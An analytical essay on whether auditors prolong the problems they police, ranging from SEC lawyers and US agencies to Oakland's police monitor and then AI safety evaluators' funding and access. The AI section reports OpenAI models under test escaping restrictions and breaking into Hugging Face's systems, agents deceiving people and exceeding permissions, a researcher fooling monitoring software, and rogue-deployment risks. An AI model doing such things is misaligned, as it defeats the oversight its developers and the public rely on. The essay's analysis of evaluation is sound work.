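*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, tracks 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, got tougher results than the others while at the SEC. For example, they recovered more of investors' losses, and their cases more often involved criminal proceedings or named the chief executive. The exception was Washington,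 where there was some evidence that lawyers who later moved to such firms had been lenient.

Talent could explain the main result even if ambition had no effect, because able lawyers would both win more and receive better job offers. Tougher results are also not necessarily fairer. If ambition did play a part, it may have pushed some lawyers to demand more than the evidence justified, which the study's measures could not detect.

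Differences between the jobs may explain the contrast. A patent applicant sees a favourable decision and benefits from it at once. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to build a strong case, and it can judge this from the public record of cases an SEC lawyer has won. A more lenient lawyer might please one defendant but would have less skill to offer employers. Toughness should therefore help an official's career most where many employers can see the official's work and none of them depends on a particular decision.

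The SEC lawyers also depended somewhat on the problem they policed, since their expertise would be worth less if companies stopped facing enforcement. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for something similar among American banking regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), and found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits better with banks needing people who understood the rules than with banks mainly rewarding leniency. Regulators could then gain from rules that are hard to understand, even if the banks they supervised never broke them. The study tracked regulators' jobs, not the rules they wrote, so it cannot show whether they acted on this incentive.

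## Histories of bodies whose problem shrank or was meant to end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) gave some support to the common belief that government agencies almost never close. It compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 (15%) had gone by 1973.

Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. If a government had founded ten agencies in 1930 and closed eight of them by 1960, he would have recorded two new agencies and no closures. Lewis avoided this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following 426 American agencies founded from 1946 onwards. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's own article prints 62%.

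The two researchers also studied agencies of different kinds and ages. Kaufman left out independent agencies, which may be easier to abolish than those inside a department. Many of the agencies on his 1923 list were already old, and Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts work.

Lewis also defined closure broadly, counting an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. Such transfers are common. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. The share of agencies whose staff had to look for other work is therefore probably well below 59%.

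These figures contradict Downs's claim that bureaus seldom die, but they don't show how often agencies close because they have succeeded. Lewis found that politics explained many closures. An agency's risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. The analysis did not record whether the agency's problem had shrunk. An agency may try to preserve its problem and still lose its political protectors in an election.

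Lewis's estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary faced more than three times the yearly risk of closure that others did. Congress set up one such agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks, and it closed at the end of 1995. But legislators presumably give temporary agencies the jobs that look easiest to finish, so having an end date may explain only part of the difference.

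Individual histories can show what an organisation did when its problem receded, but not how often auditors preserve their problems, because writers choose interesting cases. Some of the best-known cases also involve bodies that were not auditors.

### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. The foundation was a charity, but it depended on its problem as heavily as any auditor does, because fear of polio led tens of millions of Americans to send it small sums. It also paid for vaccine research, which could help end polio.

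In 1951, the year Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money, its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and told a colleague that "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete", according to Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*. The foundation still supported a trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren in 1954, and the vaccine proved safe and effective the following April. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, writes that the foundation moved too hastily for some scientists, who wanted to understand the virus better first. O'Connor could have used their objection to justify a delay.

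He expected the foundation to survive, though, so he was giving up less than it might seem. He hired Melvin Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about its future. Gallup surveyed 2,000 people about the foundation, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of its local chapters. David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia, argued in *The Volunteers* (1957) that an organisation which reaches its goal can adopt another, and that this one was well placed to do so. Like the auditor in the earlier example who could find other work, a charity that expects to find a new cause has less reason to prolong the problem it works on.

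Glasser drew up 28 criteria for the new cause, and some were plainly about money. The problem had to threaten people everywhere, so that it would suit appeals for small gifts. O'Connor thought old age would not interest the chapters. But Glasser also looked for problems other organisations neglected, and the foundation's leaders preferred problems that had solutions. In 1958 they added arthritis and birth defects to polio.

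The public was slow to support the foundation's new causes. Donations reached $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. Dron notes that donations began to drop even before the final trial results, while the foundation was describing polio as nearly beaten. Donors gave less once they thought the problem was going away, which gives an organisation a reason to hold back from solving it. The foundation recovered after it handed its arthritis work to a reorganised arthritis charity in 1964 and concentrated on birth defects.

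Dron criticizes the new cause. The foundation's publicity combined mild and severe conditions in a single statistic and presented them as common and preventable. Birth defects proved harder to eliminate than polio, which "ensured long-term program viability". O'Connor and his colleagues need not have intended this effect. The broad term "birth defects" also had other uses, such as replacing words like "monsters". But a charity that fights such a varied group of conditions will probably never run out of work, and its donors will struggle to tell how much progress it has made.

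### The Federal Bureau of Narcotics and marijuana

The US Federal Bureau of Narcotics is the standard example of an agency that exaggerated a problem to save its budget. Congress created the bureau in 1930 to enforce the laws on drugs such as heroin and cocaine, and Harry Anslinger ran it for its first 32 years. Anslinger told legislators about gruesome crimes that he blamed on marijuana, and in 1937 Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act, which in practice banned the drug nationwide.

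In *Bureaucracy and Morality* (1968), the sociologist Donald Dickson linked the Federal Bureau of Narcotics' campaign against marijuana to money. The bureau's appropriation had fallen by about a quarter between 1932 and 1936. Dickson argued that an organisation threatened in this way will try to look more necessary and widen its responsibilities, and that a law against marijuana did both. Howard Becker had earlier argued that the bureau's officials had a moral motive, and campaigned against marijuana because they saw it as an evil that the law did not cover.

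Dickson's evidence is mainly timing, which has other explanations. The bureau's budget fell during the Depression, when Congress was cutting federal salaries generally, so the cuts don't show that legislators thought the drug problem was shrinking. The budget also didn't recover after the act. Dickson could reply that it might have fallen further without the new law, or that Anslinger miscalculated, but either reply makes the theory harder to test.

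The historian David Musto argued instead in *The American Disease* (1973) that the demand for a federal law came largely from local officials and police in the south-west, where many people associated marijuana with Mexican immigrants. In his account, Anslinger at first preferred to leave the matter to the states. The bureau's early reports support this. In its report for 1931, the bureau warned that newspaper coverage was exaggerating the extent of marijuana use, which an agency looking for a new menace would be unlikely to write. But its budget had not yet fallen, so its change of tone in the following years also fits Dickson's explanation.

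In *The Puzzle of the Social Origins of the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937* (1977), John Galliher and Allynn Walker questioned whether there had been much of a campaign at all. Becker had found only four magazine articles about marijuana in the two years to June 1937, but 17 in the next two. Most of the publicity therefore came too late to have produced the law, though it could still have helped the bureau justify its work afterwards.

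The case that Anslinger over-reported the problem is fairly strong, since he presented lurid stories as if they were typical. The case that the budget caused him to do so is much weaker, because an official who wanted to please local politicians, or who had come to believe the stories, would have told Congress much the same things.

The bureau closed in 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson merged it into a new drug agency in the Justice Department. Federal drug enforcement continued and soon grew, but Lewis would still have counted the merger as a termination if the bureau had been founded late enough to be in the data.

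### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airlines' routes and fares, officially to prevent destructive competition. Stigler criticised it for keeping new long-distance airlines out of the market. In the late 1970s it began to dismantle its own rules.

By then there was good evidence that the rules were unnecessary. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged much less than regulated airlines over similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison at hearings in 1975. Passengers could see competition working in two large states, which made it hard for the board to claim that it would ruin the airlines.

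In 1977, President Jimmy Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist from Cornell University, to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board. Kahn let airlines offer lower fares and enter new routes more easily, and he urged Congress to change the law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 set dates for the board to lose its powers over routes and then fares, and for it to close. It closed on schedule at the start of 1985, and the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work, including international routes and subsidies for flights to small towns.

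Kahn had little to lose from this, since he had a professorship to return to and economists, whose good opinion probably mattered to him, widely favoured deregulation. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk stressed the influence of economists' ideas and of commission leaders willing to act on them. The board's permanent staff had more at stake, but the chairman could hire people who shared his views, and the president could choose the chairman. A body's financial interest in its own survival may therefore matter little if its leaders have good prospects elsewhere.

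It also helped that politicians of both parties could claim credit for cheaper flights. Closing an inspectorate is riskier for them because voters will know whom to blame if the old problem returns.

### The inspectors of chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, audits whether countries obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Much of its early work was watching them destroy their stockpiles. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, in Kentucky. The OPCW then confirmed that all the stockpiles its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, were gone.

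The organisation stayed open and now describes its main task as preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging. Most of that task was in the convention from the beginning. It required inspections of civilian chemical plants, which could be turned to making weapons, and it had no end date.

Inspectors were also still needed for the old problem, because declared stockpiles could reach zero while other chemical weapons remained. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectors doubted that it had declared everything, and they later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Weapons that Japan had abandoned in China during the Second World War also still needed to be destroyed.

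The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their chemical weapons by 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but Russia and the United States both missed the later date. The delays came mainly from the two countries themselves, which had to find the money and, in the American case, deal with local opposition to incinerators. The inspectors so had work for an extra decade, but they had no control over how fast the countries destroyed their weapons.

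OPCW inspectors would also have had difficulty exaggerating how many chemical weapons remained. Each country kept its own records of its stockpile, and countries that owned weapons had to pay for the checks on their destruction, so they had a reason to dispute unnecessary checks. Most OPCW staff can serve for only about seven years, so an inspector who arrived in 2018 would have had to leave at about the same time whether or not any weapons were left.

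### Oakland's police monitor

Court-appointed police monitors most closely fit the suspicion behind the Shirky principle, because their fees stop soon after a court accepts that the department has complied. The oversight of Oakland's police was the longest in American history, according to ABC News. Armstrong (2024), in *Complaint for Damages*, gives $17.8 million for monitoring and related costs to 2020. Adding roughly $1 million a year after that brings the total to about $24 million by the time the oversight ended.

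LeRonne Armstrong, the chief whom the mayor fired in February 2023, made the most detailed accusation against the monitor, Robert Warshaw, in a lawsuit against the city. The complaint alleged that Warshaw discredited one chief after another because each supposed failure of leadership justified more supervision. It quoted earlier commanders who had made similar charges. Sean Whent, the chief from 2014 to 2016, said that Warshaw had given no clear guidance on what compliance required. Ersie Joyner, a former captain, said that Warshaw treated the city as a "personal annuity" and compared him to a teacher whose whole class fails. These complaints deserve more attention than one alone would, but all of them came from people who had led the department Warshaw was criticising.

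The complaint's best evidence that Warshaw was too harsh is the case of Joshua Pawlik, a homeless man whom officers shot and killed in 2018. Anne Kirkpatrick, the chief at the time, decided not to fire anyone. Warshaw overruled her, and the city fired five officers. They appealed and won a recommendation that the city reinstate them with back pay. Warshaw may have been too harsh in this case, but the appeal concerned whether the officers should keep their jobs, so it did not settle whether the department was handling shootings properly.

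Armstrong also objected to the timing. The department was months from a possible exit when Warshaw had an outside law firm investigate how it had handled a sergeant's misconduct. Armstrong denied any wrongdoing of his own and called the misconduct routine. That description is hard to accept if, as the plaintiffs' lawyers said, the sergeant fired a bullet in a city building and then threw it off the Bay Bridge. The incidents dated from 2021 and 2022, so Warshaw had not invented a problem to delay the exit, though he may have made it look worse than it was.

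Warshaw rarely answered his critics in public, and the main reply came from the court. Judge William Orrick said in January 2023 that, for the third time since he took over the case, the city had neared compliance before a serious episode exposed "rot within the department", according to Courthouse News. Critics could cite this pattern as proof that the monitor always found something at the last moment. An honest monitor might also produce it by looking hardest just before the court gives up its power to act.

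The court had some control over the monitor's pay. In a July 2017 order, the judge then in charge reviewed the June invoices and approved $69,170 for monitoring and $12,500 for Warshaw's second job as compliance director (Henderson, 2017, *Allen, et al v. City of Oakland, et al*). At that rate, the two jobs paid about $980,000 a year. Such a review can catch inflated bills, but the next month's payment still depends on the oversight continuing.

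Jim Chanin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, blamed the police for the delay. At the final hearing, he said that for the first nine years they "did absolutely nothing" and hoped the lawyers would go away (Yassin, 2026, *Police Oversight Figures Share Recollections of OPD’s Troubling Past*). He thought they changed only when his side asked the court to put the department into receivership, which would have taken control of it from the city. Warshaw arrived in 2010, so his fees cannot explain the delay in most of those nine years. Chanin was hardly neutral, since he had sued the department and, according to KTVU, the annual cost of the oversight included lawyers' fees. His account also leaves the 14 years after 2012 largely unexplained.

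The final hearing showed how much depended on who decided whether to end the oversight. The monitor's findings informed the decision, but Orrick, a judge who earned nothing from the oversight, made it. Warshaw reported that month that slow misconduct investigations had left the department only two percentage points short of its target. But Chanin pointed out that 17% of the most serious cases were late, and Orrick had called the target "generous" a year earlier. Even so, Chanin told the court that he was "ready to go", and Orrick ended the oversight.

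Armstrong's accusation remains unproven. Warshaw had a financial reason to prolong the work, and he sometimes reached harsher conclusions than others did. But there was also plenty of real misconduct in the department for him to find, and he eventually certified every reform. Nobody has compared his decisions with those of a monitor whose pay did not depend on the outcome.

### What separated the bodies that closed

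Congress set the dates on which the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Resolution Trust Corporation closed, and a judge decided when the oversight in Oakland would end. None of these bodies could prolong itself by announcing that there was more to do. However, a legal end date is not always an independent cause of closure. Congress set the aviation board's end date after most of the argument about regulation was over, so the date may have reflected a decision to close the board more than it caused one.

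The March of Dimes and the OPCW continued because they had other work that someone would pay for. They also helped finish their original tasks, or at least confirmed that others had. Survival is therefore a poor test of whether a body preserved its problem. Closure is a poor test too, since the drug trade continued after the Federal Bureau of Narcotics closed.

Outsiders could check progress more easily in some cases than in others. Doctors counted polio cases, governments weighed their chemical weapons, and anyone could compare air fares. Oakland's settlement included numerical targets, but it was also meant to change how a police department treated people and disciplined its officers, and reasonable observers could disagree about when that had happened. A monitor can most easily prolong its work, deliberately or not, when success is a matter of judgement.

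Oakland is famous partly because its police department's federal oversight lasted longer than any other, so it is a poor guide to how monitors usually behave. Other American police departments have left federal oversight sooner, and their monitors commonly earned fees too. A fair test would have to include the departments that left after five or six years, whose monitors gave nobody a reason to sue.

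## AI evaluators: who pays them, who admits them and what they report

AI developers do most of the safety testing of their own models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, its risks and how the company tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside groups worked with several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance alone would explain.

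The study includes only what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Even so, an evaluator seems to have few possible donors and even fewer companies whose models are worth testing, so losing a donor or a company would hurt it.

### Donations, fees and free use of models

METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI, relies on donations. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding scheme based at TED, the conference organiser), foundations such as Pew and Packard, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does not charge for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of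 control*.

The companies do give METR a large supply of free tokens, the units of text they normally charge users for. If a company stopped, METR would have to pay to test that company's models or run fewer tests.

These rules protect METR from the pressure a paying client can exert, but leave it dependent on donations from people who worry about AI. If AI turned out to be easy to control, many of them would presumably donate elsewhere, as donors to the March of Dimes did once polio seemed beaten. METR's staff would probably suffer less than most specialists, because AI companies want their skills. That reduces their personal stake in the problem, but it also means they could soon work for a company they assess.

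Commercial evaluators have a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic's outside evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, and a consultancy that charges for one assessment has a reason to sell the next. Some evaluators also sell tools. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, advertises a monitoring product called Watcher on the same web page as its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company alarmed by Apollo's findings might well buy Watcher, which puts Apollo in a position a little like that of the Zurich dentists. But selling a monitor does not show that Apollo exaggerates its findings.

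### Shared funders and former colleagues

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that examining evaluators' accounts one at a time misses the larger pattern. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that had published an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. One of the letter's conditions was that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the links between the forum's members, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three.

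Page Hedley runs Guidelight, a member organisation. He previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and managed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another member. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if BP and Shell had the same links to the groups that checked their pollution.

Donors who fund work on AI risk usually want warnings about it, whereas the comparison with oil companies suggests that these links make evaluators lenient. If a donor is a billionaire who owns AI shares and also fears AI, it's hard to say which way an evaluator would have to lean to please them. Bak-Coleman's map doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed, but it shows that the field is small and that its members know each other well, which makes them more likely to share blind spots.

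Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some of the billionaires had moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former company staff had sold theirs. Defenders of evaluators had already answered similar complaints by pointing out that financial regulators also hire from banks, because few other people understand the subject. They thought critics should object to particular decisions rather than to evaluators' personal connections. That is reasonable, but outsiders seldom see the decisions in which favouritism would show.

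Personal ties may matter more than shared donors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, and it has a formal policy on conflicts of interest, but a rule as strict as the accountants' might leave it with too few qualified people.

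### Working inside the companies

For evaluators, access is at least as important as money. Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model, or see how the company uses AI internally, unless the company agrees. Brundage and colleagues observed that few developers had agreed to outside assessment by January 2026, all of them voluntarily. Testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model, through a connection shared with other testers. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of the developers.

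METR lists 15 evaluation reports published since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run, so METR did not need permission.

Since 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI companies as embedded assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do, usually in its offices. Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses already have inspectors on site. The main argument for embedding assessors is that testing a finished model can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models still being tested escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

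The table lists the main embedded assessments that evaluators had carried out or announced by the end of November 2026.

| Start | Evaluator | Company | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | METR | Anthropic | 3 weeks | Monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents |
| July | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | 6 days on site | The Hugging Face incident |
| October | METR | Anthropic | Ongoing | Risk assessments |
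| November | Apollo Research | OpenAI | 4 months | Attempts by models to undermine human control |
| November | Transluce | OpenAI | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour |

The first two were narrow. A single METR researcher carried out the March assessment. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

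Anthropic made a larger commitment in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's announcement also listed its expectations of evaluators, including financial and operational independence from the company. METR meets the financial condition apart from the free tokens, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

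OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment beforehand, and it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both judged that this fell short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked good evaluators.

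The evaluators negotiated some protection. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described in advance what its team would study and expected to publish. Readers can therefore discount a report based on partial access, though they can't tell what fuller access would have uncovered.

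An evaluator in this position depends on its client even if it never receives a fee. A company that disliked the last report could end the arrangement or let a pilot expire, and the evaluator would lose the evidence it needs for its work. It might also lose money. In its report to donors for March to June 2026, METR emphasised its "unprecedented access" to the companies' models and information, so a company that shut METR out could make it less attractive to donors.

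Shutting an evaluator out would also harm the company. Anthropic publicly promised to embed evaluators, and journalists would ask why they had left. This gives METR some bargaining power, especially when its departure would be visible and when another company has already agreed to better terms.

### What evaluators leave out

Early in 2026 METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left after a bad result.

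METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how the need for good relations with the companies affected the work. METR contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions.

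A careful auditor would leave out weak and irrelevant claims anyway. But if METR cut weak criticism more readily than weak praise, its report would favour the companies even if every remaining sentence was correct. METR's account of its choices is direct evidence of client dependence, and it is available only because METR volunteered it. An evaluator that made the same choices without disclosing them would look more independent.

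Redactions can have a larger effect. In the autumn METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but outsiders can't check whether any of the redacted evidence was merely embarrassing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

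Two weeks earlier METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic removed less from this review than from the later assessment, even though it had more power to do so, probably because the review drew only on Anthropic's own account of the risks, while the later assessment drew on a large amount of internal data. Deeper access lets an evaluator support its conclusions better, but the company may then want to keep more of the material secret.

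METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought too small and crude to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research.

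Neither kind of dependence easily explains this review. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have praised its argument, while one that needed a frightening result could have stressed how bad the argument was and left the level of risk open.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk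 of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR might have been even harsher if it didn't need access. But its disagreement with Anthropic over whether the company had crossed its own threshold was fairly serious, and METR published it while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI accuse evaluators of serving AI companies even when the evaluators' reports are accurate. They argue that testing each model for dangerous abilities lets companies continue until an outsider proves there is a danger, when the companies should have to prove that their work is safe. They add that evaluations have never stopped a release and have drawn money and talent away from efforts to pass binding laws.

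Defenders of evaluators reply that evaluators' work helped bring about some of the laws on advanced AI passed by the European Union, California and New York. They also think legislators can require an existing test more easily than they can invent one. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which supports the defenders' case. The campaigners could still be right that stricter laws would have come sooner without the evaluators, but that is very difficult to establish. The campaigners' complaint resembles non-completion, except that evaluators cannot block a model and so have no remedy to withhold.

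### Alarming findings

Evaluators could also overstate the danger. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, argues that the field's rewards favour dramatic results about what a model *can* do. Journalists and social media users notice such results, and focus much less on how often the model behaves that way. A model that deceives its developers in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in 50%.

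Leicht adds that developers can benefit from these results too, because a model that can plan a cyberattack is evidently clever. Developers also decide which outside tests to feature in their system cards. Client dependence usually leads auditors to understate problems, but it could therefore encourage an AI evaluator to overstate what a model can do. Developers benefit much less from a finding that their security is poor or that their staff ignored a warning, so an evaluator who wants to please them would probably play down faults in the company's conduct while exaggerating the model's abilities. METR's reluctance to invite comparisons between companies is consistent with this, but Leicht offers no data. The advantage to developers has also probably shrunk now that alarming results can lead to demands for new laws.

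Leicht also describes a form of problem dependence that arises from shared donors. The same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for governments to require evaluations, so the policy groups are in effect campaigning for work for their sister organisations. Opponents of regulation can easily use this against both.

The UK AI Security Institute has criticised research on scheming models for relying on anecdotes and omitting proper controls. For example, if researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost and it then lies to them, it may be following instructions. The experiment shows that the model can lie but not that it is inclined to. Mayne reports in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that some researchers, especially those who expect very powerful AI soon, nevertheless defend exaggerated "scary demos" because they attract money and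 talent to the field.

Mayne thinks these researchers are probably right about the money. But donors and the public may stop believing a field that keeps overestimating its risks, and a frightening demonstration of scheming will bring money for research on scheming while other problems go unfunded. Poor tests also make it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked. Mayne names nobody who exaggerates for money, so the essay shows that the temptation exists and that people discuss it openly, but not how many people give in to it.

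Such exaggeration might show up in what evaluators tell their donors. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR told donors that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR reported that the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when faced with hard tasks. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, and it gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

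METR reported its March assessment at Anthropic in the same way. Its researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR also reported that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been able to read the researcher's notes as well. Current models have to do much of their planning in readable text, so METR concluded that these models would find the monitors very hard to beat. METR could have made a much stronger appeal to funders by reporting only the researcher's success.

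METR told donors that rogue deployments would become harder to stop in the coming months, which gives donors a reason to keep giving. Any exaggeration in that forecast would be hard to detect at first but easier to detect later, because METR planned to repeat the exercise at the end of the year.

### Reassuring findings

Evaluators also publish reassuring results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps involved, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference.

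The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, Hong and colleagues chose a demanding test that could embarrass those who had warned of the danger, and they published a result that did not support the warnings.

Results like this are evidence against routine exaggeration, but they reduce the need for evaluators less than one might think. The trial covered models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so somebody has to repeat the work. A clean report gives inspectors in most fields less to do the next year, but in AI it may hold only until the next model is released. Developers also welcome reassuring findings, so a null result alone cannot show that an evaluator does not depend on its clients.

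All these findings would be easier to judge if outsiders could check them. In Gujarat, engineers could measure a factory's smoke again. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If competent people can disagree widely about the level of risk, nobody can say with much confidence that an evaluator has put it 20% too high or too low.

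A partial substitute would be to give several evaluators with different funding sources the same model, access and question. If those paid by developers consistently found less risk than those paid by donors, there would be reason to suspect that funding influenced the findings, but not enough evidence to tell which group was closer to the truth.

### Why harder tests are weak evidence of self-interest

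AI evaluators keep replacing their tests with harder ones. A suspicious observer may think they have run out of dangers to report and are looking for new ones, though this is not the best explanation. The suspicion resembles Levari's finding that students widened their idea of a threatening face once threatening faces became rare.

Suppose a test has 90 easy or moderately hard problems and 10 very hard ones. Two early models solve 40 and 55 problems, so the test clearly shows which is more capable. Two later models both solve the 90 easier problems and differ only on the very hard ones. Eventually every new model solves nearly everything, and the test no longer distinguishes between them, at which point researchers call it saturated.

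*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple formula for how much information a problem provides. The amount depends on the gap between the problem's difficulty and the ability of the best models, and is greatest when the two are about equal. It falls further if developers have trained their models on the problem or something very similar. As models improve, evaluators have to write problems near the new limit of the models' ability, and the cost rises steeply because fewer experts can write them.

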